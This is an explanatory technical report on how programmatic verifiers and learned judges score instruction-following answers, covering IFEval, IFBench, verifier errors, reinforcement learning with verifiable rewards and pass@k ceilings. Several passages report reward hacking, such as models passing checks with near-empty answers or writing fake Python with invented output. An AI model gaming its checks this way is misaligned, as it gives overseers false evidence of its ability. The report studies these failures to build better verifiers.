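# Rule-based verifiers and learned judges as selection and reward signals for instruction following

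## Instructions that a program can check, and the two ways of scoring an answer

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks, in the form they ask for. A model can write many different answers to one prompt, and developers use this either to pick the best answer or to train the model to write more answers like the good ones. Both uses require a score for each answer. The score can come from a short program that checks an explicit condition, such as a word limit, or from a learned judge, often another language model, that rates the answer roughly as a reader would.

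### One prompt, taken apart

A prompt might read, "Explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old in under 100 words. Keep the tone warm, use the word 'sunlight' at least twice, and do not use commas." *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a prompt into a request, which names the task, and constraints, which set conditions on the answer. Here the request is to explain photosynthesis, and the rest of the prompt sets five constraints.

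The word limit, the repeated word and the ban on commas are hard constraints, meaning that a short program can check them. Such a program, called a verifier, takes the text of the answer and returns pass or fail. To check the word limit, it splits the text at the spaces and compares the number of pieces with 100. To check the ban on commas, it searches the text for a comma. The warm tone and the requirement to write for a ten-year-old are soft constraints, because whether an answer meets them depends on what the words mean and how they come across.

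A hard constraint can sometimes replace a soft one. For example, a programmer could replace "to a ten-year-old" with a readability formula that counts syllables per word and words per sentence, which a program could check. But that would be a different constraint, because short words in short sentences can still explain photosynthesis badly.

### IFEval

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular benchmark for instruction following, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They objected that existing tests relied on human ratings, which are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, or on ratings by a language model, which are only as good as the model. They therefore left out soft constraints such as "write with a funny tone", which have no clear standard, and used instructions that do, such as "write in more than 400 words".

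IFEval has 25 constraint templates with details that vary by prompt. The word-count template, for example, can yield "at least 300 words" in one prompt and "at most 50" in another. The templates cover keywords, length, the language of the answer, capital letters, punctuation and formatting, such as bullet points or a title in double angle brackets. To make the 541 prompts, Zhou and colleagues appended one to three random constraints to each base prompt. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to rephrase the remaining prompts. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

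The benchmark has four scores, which come from two choices. One is whether to count constraints or prompts. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the answers satisfy, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose answer satisfies every constraint. If a model answers the photosynthesis prompt in 90 words, with "sunlight" three times and one stray comma, the answer passes two of the three verifiers. It earns two thirds of the credit at the instruction level and none at the prompt level. A model that satisfies each of three constraints 90% of the time, independently, satisfies all three only 73% of the time.

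The other choice is how forgiving to be. Strict accuracy runs the verifier on the answer as the model wrote it, so an answer can fail for a trivial reason. In Zhou and colleagues' example, an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the sentence in bold, which adds asterisks that break the match. Loose accuracy tries eight versions of the answer and accepts it if any version passes. The versions are every combination of three optional edits: removing the asterisks, deleting the first line (where models often write "Sure, here it is:"), and deleting the last line. For the photosynthesis prompt, an opening line like that might contain the only comma in the answer, and the loose score would sensibly accept it. It would also accept a 105-word answer with an eight-word first line, because deleting that line leaves 97 words, although the full answer is over the limit.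 Zhou and colleagues warn of this problem with word counts and present the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Their results from 2023 give a sense of how much these choices matter.

| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

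The same answers from PaLM 2 S score 43% or 59% depending on the scoring method, so "an IFEval score" with no further description could be any of the four scores. This spread within a row is more instructive than the difference between the rows, which is expected because PaLM 2 S was a much smaller model than GPT-4.

The four scores are still in use. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, uses all of them but gives zero to any answer that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it satisfies. The added rule suggests that the original verifiers can miss these faults.

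IFEval is nearly saturated as a test of leading models. In autumn 2026, the best of the 151 models on LLM Reference's *IFEval* leaderboard scored 96.8, and LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, came second. On LLM Stats' *IFEval* leaderboard, which covers 64 models, Qwen3.5-27B leads with 95.0 and the average is about 80. These leaderboards collect scores that different developers computed in their own ways, so the order at the top deserves little weight, though the general level is clear enough.

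### IFBench

By 2025, some models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argued that most models had overfitted, becoming good at the 25 templates without becoming equally good at following constraints in general. Training data could cause this. Pyatkin and colleagues point out that the developers of Nemotron-4 340B generated training data by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's own list.

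Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. Most of the requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and Pyatkin and colleagues used only conversations that the public release had held back, so that no model could have trained on them. Human annotators checked that each constraint made sense with its request. The constraints themselves are considerably stranger than IFEval's:

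- keep a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions;
- use only words whose length is a prime number;
- nest parentheses, brackets and braces at least five levels deep;
- start each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of the constraints look contrived. Each had to be checkable by a Python function, which excludes many things that users really ask for.

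When IFBench was released, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on it. Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Part of that drop is due to harder constraints rather than overfitting. Pyatkin and colleagues chose constraints to be challenging, and writing in words of prime length is harder than avoiding commas for any model, whatever its training. Their training runs are better evidence of overfitting, because adding more of IFEval's templates to the training data raised IFEval scores and made less difference on IFBench.

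Models have since closed most of the gap. Artificial Analysis is an independent organisation that tests models under uniform conditions. In late 2026, the top three models on its *IFBench Benchmark* page are Grok 4.3 with 83.3%, and Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it runs 294 single-turn questions five times each and reports loose prompt-level accuracy, averaged over all runs.

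IFBench's ranking of models looks odd beside other rankings. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, published scores by model family in May. Recent Gemini models reached 77% to 78% and GPT-5.5 reached 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored only 54% to 59%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was then near the top of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' combined measure of ability. In the same article, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis described the benchmark as not yet saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from the Index "due to saturation", but continued to run it on new models.

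Those two statements are hard to reconcile, because the best Grok model and the best Claude model were some 24 points apart in May. Perhaps the scores still differ but no longer track general ability. That June, MiniMax-M3 scored 44 points on the Index and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56. A developer's choice of what to train for would explain such a pattern better than a difference in competence, and Jackson said that most laboratories were not training hard for complex instruction following.

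*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an unrelated benchmark, also called IFBench, a few months earlier. It tests whether a scorer can tell when an answer has followed instructions, not whether a language model can follow them. Each of its 444 items consists of an instruction with several constraints, hard and soft, one answer that satisfies all of them and one that breaks at least one. The scorer has to prefer the first answer. Below, "IFBench" always means the benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues, and the other is called Peng et al.'s reward benchmark.

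### Many answers to one prompt

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, converts those numbers into probabilities, and draws a token at random. This is sampling. The temperature T sets how adventurous the draw is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Testers who want stable results use low temperatures. Artificial Analysis normally uses 0.6 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and 0 for other models. Higher temperatures give more varied answers, and Peng and colleagues used 1.0 to draw 32 answers to each prompt.

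Variety is useful because a model that usually fails on a prompt may occasionally succeed. If it satisfies all the constraints three times in ten, eight independent samples contain at least one success 94% of the time. Best-of-N selection samples N answers to one prompt, scores them, and keeps the one that the selector ranks first. This helps only if the selector can find a good answer among the samples.

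Selection uses the score only to choose which of the model's answers the user gets, and doesn't change the model. Training uses the score as a reward to adjust the model's parameters, which makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely on later prompts. If the score wrongly favors some kind of answer, the model can learn to produce that kind of answer regularly.

### Judges, reward models and what they measure

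Two kinds of learned scorer appear throughout this literature. One is the LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares answers in text, usually because a prompt tells it to. Pyatkin and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to give a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 and listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity as criteria. Yoon and colleagues used the same prompt with three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and averaged their ratings when comparing leading models.

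A reward model skips the text and returns a single number r for a prompt and an answer. Developers typically train it on pairs of answers in which people, or another model, have marked the better one. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

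Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded preferences. This procedure doesn't separate broken constraints from the other reasons somebody might like an answer less, so the model learns raters' tastes along with their judgement. Peng and colleagues cite a known tendency of reward models to favour longer and more detailed answers, which is a problem when the model has to enforce a limit of 100 words.

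A verifier has the opposite weakness, because it takes only a constraint and an answer as input, not the request. If the whole answer to the photosynthesis prompt were "Sunlight sunlight", it would pass all three verifiers without explaining anything. It has fewer than 100 words and no commas, and it uses the required word twice (if the keyword check ignores capitals, as a sensible one would). Yoon and colleagues found that leading models have produced answers almost this empty on IFBench and received full credit.

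No competent judge would rate "Sunlight sunlight" highly. But the same judge may well accept a charming explanation of 103 words when the limit is 100, because it scores the whole answer and counts unreliably. A verifier counts perfectly but checks only a narrow requirement. The practical question is which of these errors does more damage when the score is used to pick an answer or train a model, and whether combining rules and judges can avoid both. A judge that miscounts during selection spoils one answer, whereas a verifier that rewards "Sunlight sunlight" thousands of times during training may produce a model that writes little else.

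## Writing the verifiers and testing them for errors

Most verifiers are a few lines of Python, and the difficult part is deciding what they should count. The programmer lists the constraints in a prompt and decides which are hard. One workable test is whether the programmer can say, before seeing any answers, exactly what would make an answer fail. "Under 100 words" meets that test once someone defines a word, but "keep the tone warm" never does. Pyatkin and colleagues collected candidate constraints for IFBench by asking language model users which ones they had tried, and added some of their own.

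### From a constraint to a function

For the word limit in the photosynthesis prompt, the obvious function is this:

```
function under_limit(answer, limit):
    pieces = split answer at spaces and line breaks
    return (number of pieces) < limit
```

The function can wrongly reject an answer or wrongly accept one. Suppose a model explains photosynthesis in 97 words, as five bullet points that each begin with a hyphen and a space. The function counts the hyphens as words, gets 102 and rejects the answer. This is a false fail, because the answer satisfies the constraint. Now suppose the answer has 103 words and five long dashes without spaces around them, as in "leaves—which". Each dash joins two words into one piece, so the function counts 98 and accepts the answer, which is a false pass.

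A better version cleans the text before counting:

```
function under_limit(answer, limit):
    text = answer without markdown symbols and list markers
    text = text with a space in place of each long dash or slash
    pieces = split text at spaces and line breaks
    words = the pieces that contain a letter or a digit
    return (number of words) < limit
```

This version gives the correct result for both answers. It counts "ten-year-old" as one word, as most readers would, but it also counts "the-leaf-drinks-sunlight" as one word. Hardly any model writes like that unprompted, but a model might learn to do so in training if it increases the reward.

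Sentences are harder to count than words. A function that splits at full stops finds three sentences in "Dr. Lee grew 3.5 kg of beans." To count numbers, the programmer has to decide whether "1,000" is one number or two, whether "five" is a number, and whether the numerals in a numbered list count. Prompts rarely specify these details, so the programmer can either reword the prompt to include them or choose the reading that a sensible user would expect.

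The text around an answer causes errors too. IFEval's loose score deals with opening lines and bold type. The model developer Liquid AI handles two other cases in its version of the IFBench test. It deletes a model's reasoning before scoring and fails an empty answer on every constraint. Without the second rule, an empty answer would pass both a word limit and a ban on commas.

Such details can matter more than the main logic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit of programs that check answers to maths problems. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers in unusual notation. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures that one configuration should have been able to avoid.

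### Prompts that no answer can satisfy

A prompt can be impossible to satisfy even when every verification function is correct. To build training prompts, Pyatkin and colleagues attached several randomly chosen constraints to each request, and they kept a dictionary of conflicts to rule out contradictory combinations. Such a dictionary is hard to complete because their 54 templates make 1,431 pairs, and whether a pair conflicts can depend on the numbers in it. "More than ten sentences" is compatible with "fewer than 800 words" but not with "fewer than eight words". A list of pairs would also miss conflicts among three constraints. For example, an answer can meet any two of these constraints but not all three: exactly two paragraphs, at least five sentences in each paragraph, and at most nine sentences in all.

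Peng, Qi and colleagues (*VERIF*, 2025) avoided most of this problem by starting from existing instructions with answers. They had a language model list constraints that each answer already satisfied, then added those constraints to the instruction. One answer satisfies the whole set, so the constraints cannot contradict each other unless the model described the answer wrongly.

Zhou and colleagues edited every IFEval prompt by hand, but errors remained. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists revisions to 49 of the 541 prompts. Most of the errors are mild. For example, 29 prompts specified all capitals or all lowercase without mentioning that the checker also required English. But some errors penalised responses that followed the prompt. One prompt required at least four "#" characters, but the checker could count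 only the letters a to z. In five prompts, the wording contradicted the checker's settings. One of these required the letter "o" at least six times, while the checker required fewer than six. Another six prompts combined incompatible constraints, such as avoiding commas while repeating a text that contained them. Those last eleven prompts alone would lower a perfectly obedient model's score by about two percentage points, which is a lot on a benchmark where the leading models score above 95%.

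IFBench seems to have errors as well. One prompt on Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page asks for quotations nested at least three levels deep, but the sample answer marked correct has at most two levels. A plausible explanation is that the checking function treats apostrophes in words like "it's" and "one's" as quotation marks and so counts a third level.

### Testing on labelled answers

Reading the code often misses such errors, because the reader tends to make the same assumptions as the programmer. A better test is to collect real answers, have a person label each one without seeing the verifier's result, and compare the two. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a benchmark that puts up to 20 instructions in one prompt, tested 19 of its verifiers this way. It found a function that mistook the opening line of a code block for a short title. After the fix, 18 of the 19 verifiers agreed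 with the human labels every time. The other, which checked for at least two named sources, wrongly failed three of 15 answers.

Perfect agreement is limited evidence of accuracy here because each verifier was tested on only 15 to 31 labelled answers. A verifier that is wrong 18% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting 15 in a row right. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* recommends 100 answers for a full audit, and at that size a verifier with a 3% error rate would have the same 5% chance of a perfect score. Only answers that break the constraint can reveal false passes, so a sample with two of them gives almost no information about the false-pass rate, however many compliant answers it contains.

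Some signs of verifier errors take less work to find than labelling does. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports 28 defects in its own verifiers, of which 24 were false fails and two were false passes. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. They found it useful to check a verifier when several independently written solutions agreed with each other and disagreed with it. It also helped to solve each task exactly as the instructions prescribed and see whether the result passed. Both methods are easy to apply to constraints on text. If a strong model satisfies most constraints but fails one of them on every sample, the function that checks that constraint may be wrong.

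### Checks written by a language model

People can write only so many kinds of checks by hand. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 for their training set, IFTrain, and reused the 25 from IFEval. They varied the numbers and keywords to produce about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts for most experiments. A language model can write a check for a constraint that nobody planned for, but a person or an automated process then has to test the check.

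AutoIF, a method Alibaba researchers published in 2024, automated the testing too. A language model wrote new instructions, and for each one it wrote several verification functions and several test cases, each consisting of an answer and the verdict it should receive. AutoIF kept a function only if it was right on more than half of the test cases, and a test case only if more than half of the functions agreed with it. This removes isolated mistakes, such as a reversed inequality, but not a misunderstanding that the functions and test cases share, which is a real possibility when one model writes both.

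Peng and colleagues used a simpler safeguard for VerInstruct, the dataset that accompanies *VERIF*. VerInstruct has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. They used generated code to check only length, format and keyword constraints, and left the rest to a language model's judgement. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the code, and the researchers looked through the scripts and found almost no errors.

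*VERIF* also tested generated code on Peng and colleagues' earlier reward benchmark, where a scorer must prefer the better of two answers, with less reassuring results. When the worse answer broke only hard constraints, the code chose correctly 60.6% of the time. In the remaining pairs, it missed the violation, failed the good answer or didn't cover the constraint. Running a short script on answers with known verdicts is evidently a stronger test than reading it and finding nothing wrong. In *VISA*, a system that generates instructions about images (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), each new type of constraint comes with its own function, which must pass a test in an isolated environment before the system can use the constraint.

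Generated checks can go wrong in more ways when the task is more complicated. *VerifierBench* (2026) covers model-written verifiers for agents, which use software tools as well as writing text. It traces the rejections by 16 verifiers to conditions that the task never imposed. One verifier for a banking task rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted tools omitted a harmless lookup tool.

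Official verifiers tend to have the opposite fault of being too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit in which this was the most common defect. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written checks, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed. People writing verifiers seem to miss some requirements, whereas models add ones that the task doesn't have. This evidence comes from agent tasks, however, and may not apply to rules about word limits and commas.

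### What a small error rate does

Suppose that a verifier passes 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, where "good" means only that the answer satisfies the constraint. (Yoon and colleagues' example of a model that answers a request with "No. 0 1 2 3 4," to include exactly five numbers is not a false pass in this sense.) If g is the share of good answers among the samples, the chance that a pass is correct is:

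P(good | pass) = 0.95g / (0.95g + 0.05(1 − g))

Suppose a verifier passes 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. On an easier constraint, where 20% of 1,000 samples are good, it passes 190 good answers and 40 bad ones, so a pass is right 83% of the time. On a harder constraint, where only 2% are good, it passes 19 good answers and 49 bad ones, so a pass is right 28% of the time. False passes therefore do the most harm on constraints the model rarely satisfies, and they inflate estimates of what the best of many samples can achieve.

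False fails accumulate across the constraints in a prompt. If each of five verifiers fails 5% of the answers that meet its constraint, and their errors are independent, 23% of the answers that meet all five constraints will fail at least one check.

### Which error harms training more

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, and the result is the reward. In GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training makes answers more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

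Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random verifier errors do to this process. Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad answer, and let J be the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass. In their simplified model, p changes over time as

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the model improves. If J is positive, good answers pass more often than bad ones, so bad answers become rarer, and verifier errors only slow this down. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse.

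In the example above, J is 0.90 whether 20% or 2% of the samples are good. Even at 2%, where 72% of the passes are wrong, training can work if the errors are random. About 72% of groups of 16 then contain no good answer, and more than half of those contain a false pass that gets all the credit. But random errors give credit to a different kind of bad answer each time, so no one kind is consistently reinforced. A good answer is still 19 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so over many groups training favors good answers.

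Experiments with random errors broadly agree, within limits. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Rad and colleagues found that false passes did slightly more harm than false fails. With J at 0.3, a model they trained on programming tasks scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

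This is hard to apply to constraints because a rule-based verifier's errors are systematic, not random. A function that miscounts bullet points will miscount them every time, and a model can learn to avoid or exploit that error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and trained two small models against it.

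Consistent false fails mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models dropped the format and then learned arithmetic normally. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repetitive English words. Egashira and colleagues note one serious exception: if the checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model gets no signal there and can't improve.

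Consistent false passes did more harm. With clean rewards, accuracy reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, because the model could get full reward without improving at arithmetic. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output.

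Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the true scores of answers that contain a trigger with the group's average. "Certainly" tends to introduce ordinary, careful working, so rewarding it does limited damage, whereas the fake code goes with wrong answers. The trigger's frequency at the start of training also matters, because a rare trigger that goes with bad answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it. A checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of harm. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on one side of the correct answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, although it made fewer errors at first.

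Models do not learn to exploit every false pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined ordinary weak unit tests for code instead of planted errors. The share of false passes stayed flat in two of its three sets of runs and fell in the third. False passes inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but Gupta and Joshi report almost no effect on accuracy on new problems. False fails can also hurt training. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, repairing the false fails of a maths checker raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

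On this evidence, false passes are the more dangerous error, provided that the model can learn to produce them. The evidence comes from arithmetic, maths and code, and Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The sizes of these effects may therefore not carry over to constraints on text, but the mechanism probably does. A programmer with limited time should look first for false passes that the model already produces occasionally. Joining words with hyphens to beat a word limit is a minor worry because models rarely do it. If apostrophes really can pass as nested quotation marks, that flaw is worse, because contractions are so common that a model could earn the reward without ever learning to nest quotations.

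Occasional access to a perfect checker has limited benefit. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth training step, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed, but collapse still occurred. Preventing collapse took a perfect check at every second step, and even then the model in most cases kept producing the trigger alongside correct working. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, because by the end the model may be writing answers unlike any in the original test.

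## Estimating the ceiling with oracle selection

Developers can measure how much a perfect selector would gain before they build one. They sample N answers to each prompt, run the benchmark's verifiers on all of them, and count the prompts for which at least one answer passes. This method is called oracle selection, and it chooses an answer by the same measure that then scores it. No other way of choosing among those N answers can score higher, so the result is the ceiling for that model, those sampling settings and that N. If the ceiling is barely above the score of a single answer, a better selector cannot help much, and it makes more sense to work on the model or the prompt.

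### Pass@k and its estimator

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples passes. When the score is simply pass or fail, oracle selection from N samples scores exactly pass@N, because the oracle succeeds whenever there is a passing answer to choose. If each sample passes with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice nobody knows p. The obvious substitute is the share of samples that passed, but this gives answers that are too low on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p adds less to the result than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. The standard estimator avoids the problem. If c of n samples pass, then

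pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples that all failed. The fraction is the share of groups of k with no passes. Suppose 2 of 10 answers to the photosynthesis prompt pass, and k is 5. There are 252 groups of five, of which 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 78%. Using the 20% pass rate in the first formula would have given 67%.

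The estimator is unbiased because every group of five is a random sample of five answers, and the formula averages over all such groups. Developers apply it to each prompt and then average over prompts. One batch of 64 samples per prompt gives estimates for pass@1 through pass@64, but they are noisy for k near 64, and at k = 64 each prompt's estimate is either 0 or 1.

### Why the average pass rate misleads

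The order of those two steps matters. Suppose a model passes half the prompts in a benchmark 90% of the time, a quarter of them 20% of the time, and the last quarter never. A single answer passes 50% of the time on average. Somebody who put that average into the formula would predict that best-of-8 reaches 99.6%. The true figure is about 71%:

pass@8 = 0.5 × (1 − 0.1^8) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.8^8) + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.50 + 0.21 + 0 = 0.71

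| Samples per prompt | Oracle selection | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 74.3% | almost 100% |
| 64 | 75.0% | almost 100% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the middle group, because the easy prompts have little room to improve and the model fails the impossible ones however many samples it draws. The right-hand column would be correct for a model that passes every prompt half the time, but that model would also score 50% on the benchmark, so the average alone isn't enough to tell the two models apart.

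Real models look more like the mixed case. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (*The Capability Frontier*, 2026) ran 21 models ten times on each prompt of 16 benchmarks and measured their consistency. On their scale, a model scores 0% if it passes every prompt half the time and 100% if it always passes or always fails each one. The models averaged 83%, close to the 80% that the mixed example above would score, and ranged from 76% for GLM-4.6 to 90% for GPT-5-mini.

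### When the oracle is also a usable selector

Choosing answers with a benchmark's own verifiers is oracle selection. If a paper reports that best-of-8 with the IFEval verifiers raised a model's IFEval score from 70% to 85%, the 85% is the model's pass@8. It measures how often at least one of the model's eight answers passes, and it isn't evidence that anyone has built a good selector.

Developers can sometimes use the same program in a deployed system. A shop might require every product description to have fewer than 300 characters, or a booking system might accept only replies in a fixed JSON format. Because the developers know the constraint in advance, they can run the same check on live answers as in testing, so they can reach the ceiling for that constraint. They can also stop sampling as soon as an answer passes. However, the program cannot rank two answers that both pass or measure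 how well either describes the product.

Each IFEval prompt comes with a record of which verifiers apply and their settings, such as "at most 50 words", but a user who types "keep it short and don't use commas" to a general chatbot supplies none. The service would have to recognise the constraints and find or write a check for each one, which introduces errors that the oracle does not make. Until someone measures those errors, the ceiling is only an upper limit on what the chatbot could gain from selection.

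In other settings the oracle needs information that no deployed system could have. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, asked a model to predict how human annotators would divide over questions such as how sarcastic a reply was. Their oracle chose the prediction closest to the annotators' real ratings.

### Measured ceilings for instruction following

In a pilot for *VERIF*, Peng and colleagues measured pass@k on IFEval for two 2024–25 models, Tülu 3 SFT and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using strict prompt-level scoring. They report that pass@64 was more than 20% above pass@1, which presumably means percentage points. They read this gap as room for reinforcement learning to improve the models, because training can make occasional good answers more frequent.

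Their later results fit that reading. Training raised the share of prompts that Tülu 3 SFT passed with a single answer from 68.4% to 84.5%, and raised the other model's share from 59.9% to 75.6%. These gains of about 16 points are smaller than the gap of more than 20 points that the pilot found, so both models could have made them without passing any prompt they couldn't already pass in 64 attempts.

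Fowler and colleagues give more recent ceilings. Their models include GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their benchmarks include LiveBench-IFEval, a later test in the style of IFEval.

| Method on LiveBench-IFEval | Score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.0% |
| Best model for each prompt, chosen before it answers | 87.4% |
| Best of 21 answers, one from each model | 92.7% |
| Best of 210 answers, ten from each model | 100.0% |

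The second row describes a perfect router, which sends each prompt to the model most likely to succeed. The last two describe oracle selection from a pool of answers. Much of the improvement comes from mixing models, because a prompt that one model never passes may be easy for another. Generating the 210 answers costs about 27 cents per prompt, roughly 100 times as much as one answer from the best model. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that builds model routers, so they have an interest in large gains from combining models. They do state plainly that the last two rows assume a selector that is free and never wrong.

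The ceiling also depends on what one compares it with. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, built a benchmark called JETTS that tests judges as selectors on IFEval and seven other datasets. For each prompt it has ten answers from one model: nine at a temperature of 1.0 and one at 0, known as the greedy answer. JETTS scores a selector by how much it improves on the greedy answer:

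h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy)

A selector that matches the oracle scores 1, and one that always returns the greedy answer scores 0. Random choice averaged −0.19 over the whole benchmark, because sampling at high temperature made the typical answer worse. A selector would therefore have to close about a sixth of the gap between random choice and the oracle just to match the greedy answer, which takes a tenth as much compute to generate. Even a selector that seems much better than random choice may not improve on the greedy answer, which people would otherwise use.

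Estimating the ceiling for soft constraints requires a learned grader instead of a verifier. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) samples up to 40 answers to each of 400 medical and scientific questions and uses GPT-OSS-120B to grade them against question-specific criteria. The ceiling for N answers is the highest grade among them. Two other models act as selectors, so a selector's biases cannot inflate its own score. But the ceiling still depends on GPT-OSS-120B's grades, and taking the highest one favours answers that the grader happens to overrate.

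### What a ceiling depends on

The ceiling depends on both the model and how it is sampled. With enough samples, almost any answer is reachable in principle. Lowering the temperature reduces the benefit of each extra sample, while raising it tends to make each answer worse. The prompt also matters. When a small model failed to produce any answer that met a difficult constraint, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, told it to focus on that constraint first and sampled again. Changing the prompt in this way may make it easy to obtain answers that are absent from 64 ordinary samples.

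A high ceiling also doesn't mean that a real selector will get near it, because the gain depends mostly on the selector. In Ruiz and colleagues' sarcasm task, choosing the best of ten predictions would have cut the error from 1.00 to 0.51, but choosing with an LLM judge left it at 1.01. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found only a weak correlation between the room for improvement and the improvement that selectors achieved. On one benchmark, the oracle was only about 11 points above a majority vote, but selection gained 9.4 of them.

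### Choosing and scoring on the same samples

Some ceilings are too high because researchers use the same sampled answers to choose the best model and to score it. If 21 models each pass a prompt half the time and each gives ten answers, the luckiest model will pass on about 79% of its answers on average. A researcher who picks that model as the best for the prompt and reports 79% overstates its pass rate by 29 percentage points, because it will still pass only half the time on new answers.

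Fowler and colleagues found that this error raised the perfect router's average score across their benchmarks from 88.8% to 89.4%. On LiveBench-IFEval, where the uncorrected score was 88.1%, it added less than a point. The error grows with the number of options and shrinks with more samples per option.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, used cross-validation to correct an oracle estimate on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Two small models answered each question 64 times. For each question, the oracle used the correct answer to choose how many of these samples to include in a majority vote. Bahuguna repeatedly split the samples in half, chose the number of votes on one half and scored that choice on the other.

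| Model | Same samples | Held-out samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7% | 38.1% |

The correction is 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama. In a further check that included the option of using every available vote, the overstatement was 4 to 5 points, a large part of the ceiling's original 14 to 17 point gain over a single answer.

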